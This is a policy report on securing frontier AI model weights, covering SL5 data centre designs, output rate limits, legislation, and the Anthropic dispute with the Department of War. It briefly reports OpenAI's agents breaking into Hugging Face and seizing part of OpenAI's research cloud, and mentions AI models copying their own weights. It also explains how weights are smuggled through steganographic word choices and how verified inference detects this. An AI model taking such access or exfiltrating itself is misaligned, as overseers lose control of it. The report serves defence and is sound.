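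Each enclave has to fit into one facility and can't have a network link to another enclave. Transfers too big for the narrow permitted exit have to travel on encrypted drives. These rules stop a thief from sending the weights out over a cable, but the Task Force acknowledges that they may make it impossible to train one model across distant sites. One idea, which it calls speculative, is for the sites to exchange drives once a day.

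**Encryption during use.** Encryption usually protects a file in storage or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. The Task Force wants AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside themselves and encrypt the results before sending them out. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server, or tapped the cables between chips, would get only scrambled data. The chips now on sale fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and commercial designs don't claim to resist a physical attack. An intruder might also combine several permitted operations to leak data. Chipmakers need years to add such features, and the extra encryption takes some processing time.

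Under two-person control, two authorised people would have to approve any important operation on the weights or their encryption keys, and nobody could be alone in the protected area. This would stop a bribed or blackmailed employee acting alone, but not two working together. The company would also need more staff who are highly vetted. A repair technician would need an escort, so a fault at night could last until two approved people arrived.

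**Protection against signal leakage.** Computers give off faint radio signals and sounds, and their power use changes with what they calculate. A nearby spy can sometimes work out an encryption key from these signs. The draft requires metal shielding and filtered power, and bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Staff would have to leave their phones outside and could not hold video calls inside.

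A part altered in the factory could let an attacker past all the other defences, so the company would assess its suppliers and inspect critical parts, for example by X-ray, before using them and at intervals afterwards. These checks limit the choice of suppliers and delay repairs. The company would also hold outside training data in a separate area while software, and in doubtful cases people, checked it for hidden attacks. The Task Force admits that current detectors can't reliably catch a skilled attacker.

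The protected areas would follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most secret intelligence. They would have soundproof walls, no ordinary windows, motion sensors, and entrances with two interlocking doors to stop anyone slipping in behind an employee. Guards would have five or 15 minutes to respond to an alarm, depending on how staff stored the secrets. These features protect against burglary and eavesdropping but are hard to add to a finished data centre.

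### A limit on outgoing data

Isolation can fail without anyone noticing, as OpenAI and Anthropic both found in 2026, so the draft also calls for hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave each second. The limit works even if the company has not detected the intruder. Detection can't be relied on because ordinary monitoring may not be able to handle the amount of data in an AI data centre, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*.

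A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1 terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

Compression weakens this defence. Compressed models ordinarily have to run quickly, but a thief can accept one that needs a lot of repair after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* tested this on a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The researchers grouped similar weights and stored a short code for each group, which reduced the model to 1.15 bits per parameter. They then retrained the decompressed model on about a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of its original training data. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by only 1.6 percent.

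The researchers also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters might shrink to 0.1 bits per parameter. If both results held for a model with a trillion parameters, the copying times would be:

| Bits per parameter | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 gigabytes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 100 years |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days | 14 years |
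| 0.1 | 12.5 gigabytes | 100 seconds | 28 hours | 15 months |

The bottom row is speculative. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the researchers measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, not how well the model worked afterwards. Their result for a 7-billion-parameter model is also less alarming. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, it scored 48.5 on the knowledge test, compared with the roughly 70 its developer had reported for the original. However, the researchers used much less retraining in this case. The thief also has to run the compression inside the data centre, which the ban on unapproved software should make difficult.

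The faster a thief copies the weights, the fewer chances the company has to notice. Suppose the company has a 1 percent chance of detecting the theft on any given day. A thief who needs 93 days then has a 39 percent chance of finishing undetected, but one who needs 13 days has an 87 percent chance.

The table's last column shows a much stricter limit. For SL3, RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1 percent of the size of the weights. Even with the compression the researchers tested, a thief would need 14 years to steal the weights under this limit. The limit allows an average of about 2,500 bits, or roughly 80 tokens, per second, which may be enough for a research team that needs only test scores and short answers. The Task Force suggests saving capacity by deleting the model's written reasoning and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

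### Can an SL5 data centre serve millions of users?

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. A million such users would receive 30 gigabytes a day and use up RAND's yearly allowance in eight hours. Half an hour of speech a day, at 32 kilobits per second, comes to about 7 megabytes per user, so a voice service with a million users would send out the equivalent of the whole 1-terabyte model every three or four hours.

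An intruder can use this traffic to smuggle data out by hiding it in the answers, a technique called steganography. Customers would complain if they received parts of a model instead of answers, so the intruder opens ordinary customer accounts and makes the server choose between two equally natural words according to the next bit of the stolen file. Each answer still reads normally, and software at the other end turns the word choices back into data.

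*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect an intruder who hides stolen weights in a model's responses by changing its choice of words. A model uses random numbers to choose its words, and a company can record the seed used to generate them. A separate, trusted server can then process the same prompt with the same seed and check whether it would have chosen the same words. The intruder's changes show up as mismatches, but small differences between machines also cause some mismatches, so an intruder can still hide a little data among them.

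In a test on a model with 30 billion parameters, checking answers on a second server left an intruder less than 0.5 percent of the traffic to use for smuggling out data. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. A thief who first compressed the model to 144 gigabytes would need only about a month. The company also has to pay for the second server, although checking an existing answer is faster than writing one.

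A later paper, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), makes such checks more practical. If a company tests every answer, false alarms normally build up until staff ignore them. The new method keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however long the checks continue. It quickly caught intruders who didn't know the seed, but some who knew it and sent only a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for at least 250 answers.

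At 0.03 bits per token, an intruder would need about 38 trillion tokens to send the 144-gigabyte version of the model. If customers each received ten pages a day, that would take a million of them more than 15 years, or 100 million of them about two months. The intruder would also have to control all the servers and stay undetected far longer than the paper tested. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it. The SL5 draft addresses that danger separately by keeping keys in a protected part of the chip that the server can't read.

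The Task Force mostly avoids the problem of serving customers. The public cannot reach any part of its SL5 network, and the group expects the main user to be a company close to automating its own AI research, which would gain more from using its best models internally than from selling them. RAND's version of SL5 makes an exception for serving customers, but it would have to rely on methods like these. Rinberg and colleagues describe theirs as a step from SL3 to SL4 that only lays a basis for SL5.

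A company could therefore keep its best model in an SL5 data centre and sell weaker ones from ordinary data centres. This would protect the best model only until the company wanted to sell it too, which might be a few months later. No one has shown that an SL5 data centre can serve millions of customers directly.

### The Gladstone study

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the best-known warning about existing data centres. It was published by Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and staff of AI companies. They also toured large data centres with former soldiers to look for weaknesses, and they describe a November 2024 visit in detail.

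Harris and Harris report that one of the former soldiers said sabotage costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key part of such a data centre. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take six months to a year, leaving a facility worth more than $2 billion out of use. Harris and Harris say that simple, cheap additions to the building could block the least expensive versions of the attack.

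Harris and Harris also warn that China makes many of the transformers, generators and other parts that data centres need, and could hide a means of sabotage in them or deliver them late. They are especially worried about a small chip that monitors a server even when the server is off. Whoever controlled one would have deep access to the server. A single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of these chips. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence was to control the whole supply chain, from the mine to the installed part.

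They say the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American AI companies. They saw a demonstration in which hackers worked out the structure of a small AI model from its power use alone. They think it plausible that some states could steal weights directly through signal leakage, which most experts had considered too slow.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Market data can confirm ASPEED's share or China's role in making transformers, but not that anyone has tampered with the parts. Harris and Harris cite a television network's news story, not a technical report, for the claim that saboteurs have put hidden electronics in Chinese transformers. They blacked out the weapon, the target and the reasons for their view on signal leakage because publishing them could help an attacker. Most of their sources are anonymous, and the figures for the attack's cost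 and damage are their interviewees' estimates.

The sabotage claim is still believable. In 2013, gunmen with rifles disabled 17 transformers at an electricity substation near San Jose, and repairs took about a month. The attack shows that cheap sabotage can do great damage, although the repairs were much faster than the estimate in the Gladstone study. The theft claims have less support. Employees told Harris and Harris that states were regularly stealing leading models, but Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of weights.

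Other writers have sometimes repeated the study's claims more confidently than the evidence allows. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, wrote that the study "documents significant vulnerabilities at every level" and used it to argue for government audits of the data centres that hold the most dangerous models. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* noted that the study doesn't argue for or against a national project to build superintelligence.

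### Plans, costs and dates

In a May 2025 talk, one of the Task Force's leaders said the goal was to make SL5 possible for American AI companies within three years (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). By March 2026 the target was 2028 or 2029. The group wants companies to have the buildings, chips and suppliers ready, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It doesn't expect them to work under SL5 all the time.

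The Institute for Progress' *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a two-to-three-year government programme. Its author, Sella Nevo, also led the RAND report that defined Security Level 5 (SL5). The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether it could convert an existing one. It would then build small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. These sites could also take in a model in an emergency, if its developer discovered after training that it was unusually dangerous. Finally, the government would build full-size data centres, which it would own and run with companies, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

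The Institute for Progress estimates that the full-size facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars, but it gives no detailed budget. No public estimate seems to separate the cost of security from the cost of the chips and power that any large data centre needs.

Harris and Harris report a less hopeful schedule. An unnamed security expert who works with the AI companies told them even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". The expert thought SL5 would almost certainly need completely new buildings, and construction alone can take more than a year. A former Israeli cyber operative told them even specialists underestimate how hard SL5 would be. The Task Force's date is therefore possible only if companies include the measures with long lead times in the data centres and chips they are designing now.

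The US government's plans are less specific. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. A year later, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The public could comment on the draft until 25 September 2026. The draft gives builders a starting point, but it is not a standard for SL5.

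In section 4(b) of NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), Trump gave his science adviser and budget director until 3 September to write a plan for the national security agencies' computing needs. The plan should include high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI in national security work, though the range depends on funding from Congress. These facilities would not protect the developers' own copies of their models. The memorandum doesn't require officials to publish the plan.

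The national laboratories already combine AI with secret work. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer, that Livermore uses advanced computing to track the spread of weapons, and that Sandia is developing AI to detect threats to nuclear command systems. In NSPM-11, Trump told the Energy Secretary to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, which uses the laboratories' data and computers.

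The laboratories have experience that AI companies lack, but these partnerships are not a test of SL5. Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 to develop AI models with industry, which is less than 1 percent of even $20 billion. CSIS also warns that the partnerships create new risks. Nuclear weapons systems are on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding research is not. A hacker looking for a company's AI secrets there might also find information related to nuclear weapons, and the government might mistake commercial spying for preparation to attack the nuclear arsenal.

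### What only the government can supply

Companies can build thick walls and buy better chips, but the government holds the classified knowledge of which attacks these defences must withstand. That knowledge affects the design of the building as well as daily security. For example, if the NSA knew that a state could pick up a certain signal from 200 metres away, an architect would need to know before choosing the site. A former military security specialist told Harris and Harris that he wouldn't trust an AI chip to resist a state unless the NSA or CIA had helped design it.

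The government also controls access to some of the equipment. Its agencies and contractors can buy encryption devices that meet a higher NSA standard than those available to ordinary companies, and some trusted chip factories work only on government contracts.

Commercial testers can't fully imitate a leading intelligence service, so the Institute for Progress wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to test important AI systems four times a year by attacking them. The agencies would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords. The SL5 draft lets a company's own security chief certify the building, and the Task Force asks whether that gives real assurance compared with a government inspection.

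Only public authorities can issue permits. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a large gas-fired power plant takes five to seven years to open but could take little more than two if the government removed delays in permits and supplies. Faster permits would help an insecure data centre open on time just as much as a secure one, and would give nearby residents less chance to object to pollution. Officials could reasonably make faster approval conditional on security measures.

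The leading developers and their partners already pay for very expensive data centres. The Institute for Progress argues that they will still spend too little on security, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft and a company that paid for SL5 when its competitors did not would fall behind. Public money would solve this, but so would a rule requiring all the developers to pay at the same time. A subsidy is easier to justify for research and pilot sites that every company could learn from than for one company's commercial data centres.

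It is also unclear which agency would organise this help. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that the government has not designated data centres as critical infrastructure, a status that power stations and hospitals have. As a result, no federal agency is responsible for studying new threats to them or leading the response to an attack. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, proposes steps that would not require SL5 or a new building. The Commerce Department would map where data centre parts come from and discourage companies from buying them in China, and companies would have to report cyberattacks on important AI data centres to the Department of Homeland Security.

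## Compulsory security through defence contracts, statutes and incident reports

Security partnerships and the NSA's guidance are voluntary for frontier developers, but the contracts they sign are binding. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Department of War to write security rules for AI into its contracts. A Senate bill would also make companies that supply the department with frontier models report stolen weights within three days. The European Union and some US states have rules that apply even to developers that sell nothing to the military.

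### Section 1513

Section 1513 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the defence department to write a framework of standards for the digital and physical security of the AI it acquires. The department must then change its purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow those standards.

The section covers a model's weights, source code, training data and methods. The framework has to deal with risks including theft, accidental exposure, tampering, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and insiders. The passage on insiders refers to the department's own workforce, but the general wording on theft would cover an engineer at an AI company who copied the weights. The department could therefore write detailed rules about the companies' staff but isn't clearly required to. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions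 in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) adds that an insider or outsider could secretly train a military model to act against its commanders' intentions. The wording on tampering and poisoned data covers that danger.

The rules will bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department, so they will cover a cloud provider that only stores a model. Small companies get no exemption, but the department should fit the requirements to each company's task. A model that the department has not acquired appears to fall outside the rules, even if it is the developer's most capable one. The rules would still cover any code and methods that model shares with one the department uses.

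The strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, which include the government's classified networks. If the department follows this wording closely, companies at or just below RAND's SL3 will need to strengthen their security considerably.

The department also has to weigh these benefits against the drawback of slowing AI development. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, think the department is likely to favour speed, pointing to a January 2026 memo in which Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins". They urge Congress to check that the department gives proper attention to risks such as tampering.

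*CMMC for AI?* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell, notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, when the department owed the defence committees in Congress a progress report. Whether they received one is not publicly known, and the department does not appear to have published even a draft of the framework by early December. A review of how the department secures AI was due on 31 August, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, but that review falls under Section 1512, which covers the department's own practices.

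### The Pentagon's certification for suppliers

Section 1513 requires the department to build on its existing rules where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether military suppliers protect the department's sensitive information.

Before CMMC, the department mostly relied on suppliers to assess themselves. A Justice Department settlement announced in March 2025 shows the weakness of that approach. MORSECORP, a defence contractor, had scored itself 104 out of a possible 110. An outside consultant later put the true score at minus 142, and the company took almost a year to correct its score. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

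CMMC was meant to replace many of these self-assessments with outside checks. Suppliers with more sensitive information would have to meet 110 requirements, and most of these suppliers would have to pay an independent assessor every three years. The department announced the programme in 2019 but did not begin putting it into contracts until 10 November 2025, according to its chief information officer. In its 2024 rule, the department estimated that an outside certification would cost a small company about $105,000 over three years, on top of the cost of the security itself.

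The second phase, which would have made outside assessments much more common, was due to begin in November 2026. On 13 July the Department of War (2026) suspended it and began a review of the whole programme. Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for purchasing, said the decision removed "paralyzing costs" while keeping a strict baseline. Suppliers must still assess themselves and protect the department's information.

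Seven years after announcing CMMC, the department is therefore relying mainly on suppliers' own scores again. That is a bad sign for Section 1513, which needs a way to check much harder measures. The cost argument is much weaker for frontier developers, since $105,000 is less than many of them pay one engineer in a year.

CMMC would not protect model weights well even if the department restored it. Its requirements cover government information on a company's computers, and the company's own weights normally aren't government information. The requirements are also old, because a memo to contracting officers from the Department of War (2026) keeps the second revision of the underlying standard, which NIST published in 2020 and replaced in 2024.

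### What RAND learned from other industries

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), examines how the United States enforces security in other high-risk industries. It compares seven sets of rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care, and draws on interviews with experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. Government agencies and industry groups created these rules because they believed market forces alone did not produce enough security.

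Mitch and colleagues found that successful rules depend on four elements:

- an organisation with the authority, money and expertise to run them
- clear security requirements
- a way to verify that companies comply
- penalties, or benefits that the organisation can take away

Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained. They also recommend matching the requirements to each company's risk and resources, and consulting the affected companies.

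The three industries show why verification and lasting authority matter. The US nuclear regulator stages a mock attack on each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, so it sees how the guards perform. In health care, an inspector general found in 2024 that the government's audits of medical privacy and security had checked only eight of 180 requirements. The chemical programme had inspectors and penalties, but Congress let its authority expire in July 2023, so CISA could no longer require the sites to do anything.

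Section 1513 so far provides only part of what RAND recommends. The department has the authority to run the scheme and can end a contract if a supplier breaks the rules. But the requirements don't exist yet, and the department has suspended the wider use of outside assessments that it could have built on.

For AI, Mitch and colleagues describe four options. Under the strictest, Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Developers of high-risk models would have to register them and submit security plans, and the regulator could inspect their sites, try to break into their systems and suspend their operations. The government could instead approve developers for federal use after an outside audit, or the industry could run its own certification scheme. The last option is voluntary cooperation, similar to the partnerships in the June 2026 memorandum.

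Mitch and colleagues rate the new regulator best for security and compliance but worst for the burden on industry. Voluntary cooperation gets the opposite ratings. Approval for federal use, the option closest to Section 1513, falls in the middle because a developer can avoid it by not selling to the government, and strict requirements might make developers more likely to do that. These ratings are judgements, since no country has tried all four options on AI companies. They do not recommend one option for every situation, but say that strict government rules may be justified if officials think frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the danger looks smaller.

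### A bill to make developers report incidents

Inspectors can visit only occasionally, so RAND's three schemes for enforcing security standards also require companies to report incidents. On 2 June 2026, U.S. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a reporting duty for military AI suppliers in S.4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The duty would apply to companies that supply the Department of War with "frontier" models, and the Secretary of War would decide which models count as frontier.

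The duty covers any model the supplier develops or hosts, including one it has never offered to the military. In this respect the bill is broader than Section 1513. A supplier would have 72 hours from discovery to report:

- theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including attempts by an AI model to copy its own weights
- attempts by a foreign adversary to obtain sensitive information, including through insiders
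- a compromise of the software, hardware or other supplies behind a model
- tampering with training data, safety filters or monitoring

It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour by a model, such as unauthorised action or a large and undisclosed increase in hacking ability. The Secretary could add other kinds of incident.

Reports would go to the under secretary responsible for research. The department would pass them to at least six other offices, including the NSA's AI Security Center and Cyber Command, and notify Congress's armed services committees within a week. The bill does not name CISA or the FBI as recipients, though the Secretary could add them. This omission is a weakness if an employee is about to leave the country, as Linwei Ding was when Google referred him to the FBI two days before his flight to Beijing.

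The bill might not have covered Ding's theft, because he took know-how rather than weights and the judge found no sign that he was working for the Chinese state at the time. It might not have covered OpenAI's 2023 forum breach either, since the hacker took design details and OpenAI believed he had no link to a foreign government. A spy for a friendly country might also fall outside the 72-hour rule on foreign adversaries. A better bill would require companies to report any serious theft of know-how, because they often can't tell within three days whom the thief was working for.

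The bill would probably have covered much of what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research cloud. But the reporting deadline runs from discovery, and OpenAI's staff had misread earlier warnings. The bill partly addresses this for worrying behaviour by a model, where the deadline runs from when a reasonable person would think the behaviour important.

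The bill requires a report whenever there is "credible evidence" of an attempt to compromise the weights, so a company that faces attempted break-ins every day could also overwhelm officials with reports. The department would have 90 days to explain which incidents are serious enough to report, and the number of reports would depend largely on that guidance. The reports would be another target for spies. The bill requires the department to protect them, but it also requires copies to go to many offices.

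S.4656 contains no fine for a company that fails to report. The duty to report would be part of the contract, so the department could use its usual remedies, such as ending the contract or refusing to renew it. It might hesitate to do either to a supplier it depends on.

Military suppliers already have 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects the department's protected information. The bill would extend that deadline to incidents affecting the developer's own secrets. It would also limit the military's use of AI in nuclear targeting, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to pass. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and does not appear to have left it by early December. If it doesn't become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, Gillibrand will have to introduce it again.

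### The defence act for fiscal year 2027

Part of such a bill can still become law if Congress adds it to the yearly defence act. The House passed its version for fiscal year 2027 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate's version, *S. 4784* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026), reached the full Senate's calendar on 15 June. Congress was still negotiating the final text on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal* (Huber, 2026).

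Both versions deal with incidents involving military AI. The House Armed Services Committee's early outline of the House bill lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate version would create a central store of incident reports as part of its rules on autonomous weapons and AI, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary. It would also require security standards for the department's AI agents.

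These provisions appear to concern AI that the department itself uses. They would cover a system that failed on a military base, but might not cover a theft from a developer's data centre. The AI and cybersecurity part of the Senate committee's summary does not mention any duty on companies to report stolen weights.

The Senate version would also help small businesses pay for outside CMMC certification. That would address much of the Pentagon's complaint about cost while keeping the checks. But the grants will achieve little if the department no longer requires the certificates.

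### Rules that don't depend on defence contracts

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to keep the models and the computers they run on adequately secure. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how they can comply. A company that signs it must name the attackers it intends to stop, including outside criminals and insiders, and choose security measures to match.

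The code's suggestions overlap with RAND's and include encrypting the weights, checking the backgrounds of people who could reach them and hiring outsiders to test the defences. An earlier draft used RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final code does not set a level. It doesn't require this protection for a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, which makes sense because a thief would gain little from stealing it. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to the company.

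California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train very large models must publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan must explain how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company. The law doesn't specify how good the protection must be, so a developer can comply by following a modest plan. It also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives the state another way to learn that a developer isn't following its plan.

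New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Deadline for reporting stolen weights | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Companies that develop or host AI for the US military | Not yet set | Not stated |
| S.4656 (a bill) | Companies that supply frontier models to the US military | 72 hours | Not stated |
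| EU AI Act and code | Developers of the most capable models sold in the EU | Five days, under the code | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | 15 days, if the theft led to death or injury | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours, if the theft counts as a safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

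California's reporting rule would not cover the kind of theft this security is mainly meant to prevent. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model, probably no one would be injured at first, so the developer would not have to tell the state. The EU code treats the copying of weights as a serious incident even if no one is injured.

The fines also differ greatly. The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion up to $600 million, which would pay for a great deal of security. A $1 million fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a leading model, although a public finding that a company had broken its own safety plan might hurt the company more than the fine.

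The voluntary accord that six companies, including Meta, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 provides for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not. But the audits cover the safety of the models, not the theft of their weights. The government also has no penalty to impose under the accord if a company misses a deadline or hires a lenient auditor.

### Should security be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory rules argue that voluntary security puts the most careful company at a disadvantage to rivals that do less, and that a rule for all developers removes much of this disadvantage. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, but they are among those who would gain most from stealing a poorly protected American model, so weak security would not keep American companies ahead for long.

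Rules also give inspectors something to check, so the public would no longer have to rely on anonymous ratings and the companies' own statements.

Critics reply that written rules go out of date and can lock in poor practice. The Pentagon, for example, uses a standard that NIST replaced two years ago. AI security is changing much faster than ordinary office security, so a company might spend money on meeting an obsolete requirement instead of stopping a new kind of attack. The EU avoids some of this problem by specifying which attackers a company must stop and letting the company choose how, but inspectors then find it harder to judge whether the company has done enough. RAND's strictest option combines the two approaches. Regulators could require the measures that experts already agree on, such as logs of who opens the weights, and test the rest of a company's security with realistic attacks.

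The burden on small firms is a serious objection to CMMC, which covers many thousands of ordinary manufacturers, but a weaker one to rules for frontier developers, because lawmakers can exempt small companies, as California did with its revenue threshold. Section 1513 has no threshold, so its effect on small AI suppliers will depend on how carefully the department adjusts the requirements. The law firm Freshfields says that companies that invested early in the Pentagon's existing security requirements gained a competitive edge, and it expects the same with AI.

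The limited reach of defence contracts is a harder problem. A developer that gives up military work escapes Section 1513, yet a foreign state would want its weights just as much. Contract rules can still help, since a company that rebuilds its systems for the Pentagon may use the same protection for all its models. But the companies with the weakest security have the most reason to avoid defence contracts. To protect every leading model, Congress needs a law that applies to developers regardless of who their customers are.

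Such a law can take effect quickly. California's came into force about three months after the governor signed it, partly because it lets developers write their own plans. However, Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that Congress might use the 2027 defence act to override state AI laws, a proposal it had dropped from the previous year's act. If Congress did so without setting a federal standard, American developers would lose a security duty that is already in force, while those that supply the military would still be waiting for the framework under Section 1513.

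## The Anthropic dispute and the argument over government involvement

In March 2026 the Department of War labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, using powers that Congress had created to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its Claude models for two purposes. Although the dispute is about military use of AI rather than theft, it affects how far AI companies will trust the government with information about their security weaknesses, because the department also contains agencies that can vet a company's staff and study its defences.

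### What each side wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. By then the department was using Claude Gov, a version for national security work with fewer restrictions than the public one. Claude Gov's terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

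That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare (roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves). Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

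Department officials objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. That would be hard to do during a battle. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow any lawful use, and he told Amodei that no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns.

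Each side had a reasonable point. Elected officials, unlike Anthropic's managers, answer to voters for military decisions. But companies can normally refuse to sell a product for a use they consider unsafe, and the department could have bought from someone else.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation, which he signed on 3 March, was narrower, covering only work for the department.

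### The two designations

Michael set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He described Claude as a black box controlled by a hostile company that might alter or disable it during an operation. He complained that Anthropic had used the press to pressure the department. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and that Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

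Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply Chain Security Act, from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
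| Ruling | Unlawful, on 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, on 25 September 2026 |
| Main reason | Officials were punishing Anthropic's speech, and it did not fit the definition | Anthropic's control over Claude was a real risk, whatever its motives |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco had already suspended the first designation in March. By August, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to read. It did not dispute that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model after delivering it, or that the department and its cloud providers tested each version before approving it. The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust the company. Lin found that this distrust rested mainly on Anthropic's public criticism, which the Constitution protects.

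She also thought the officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage. Days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had considered declaring it essential to national security. The day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In court, officials cited a leaked memo in which Amodei accused the department and OpenAI of lying about their agreement with each other, but the memo became public only after Hegseth had made his decision.

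Supporters of the department thought Lin had missed the main danger. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Soon after the designation, Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real questions about reliability but doubted that the law allowed Hegseth's response.

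The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation during a war, weighing the military's needs against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

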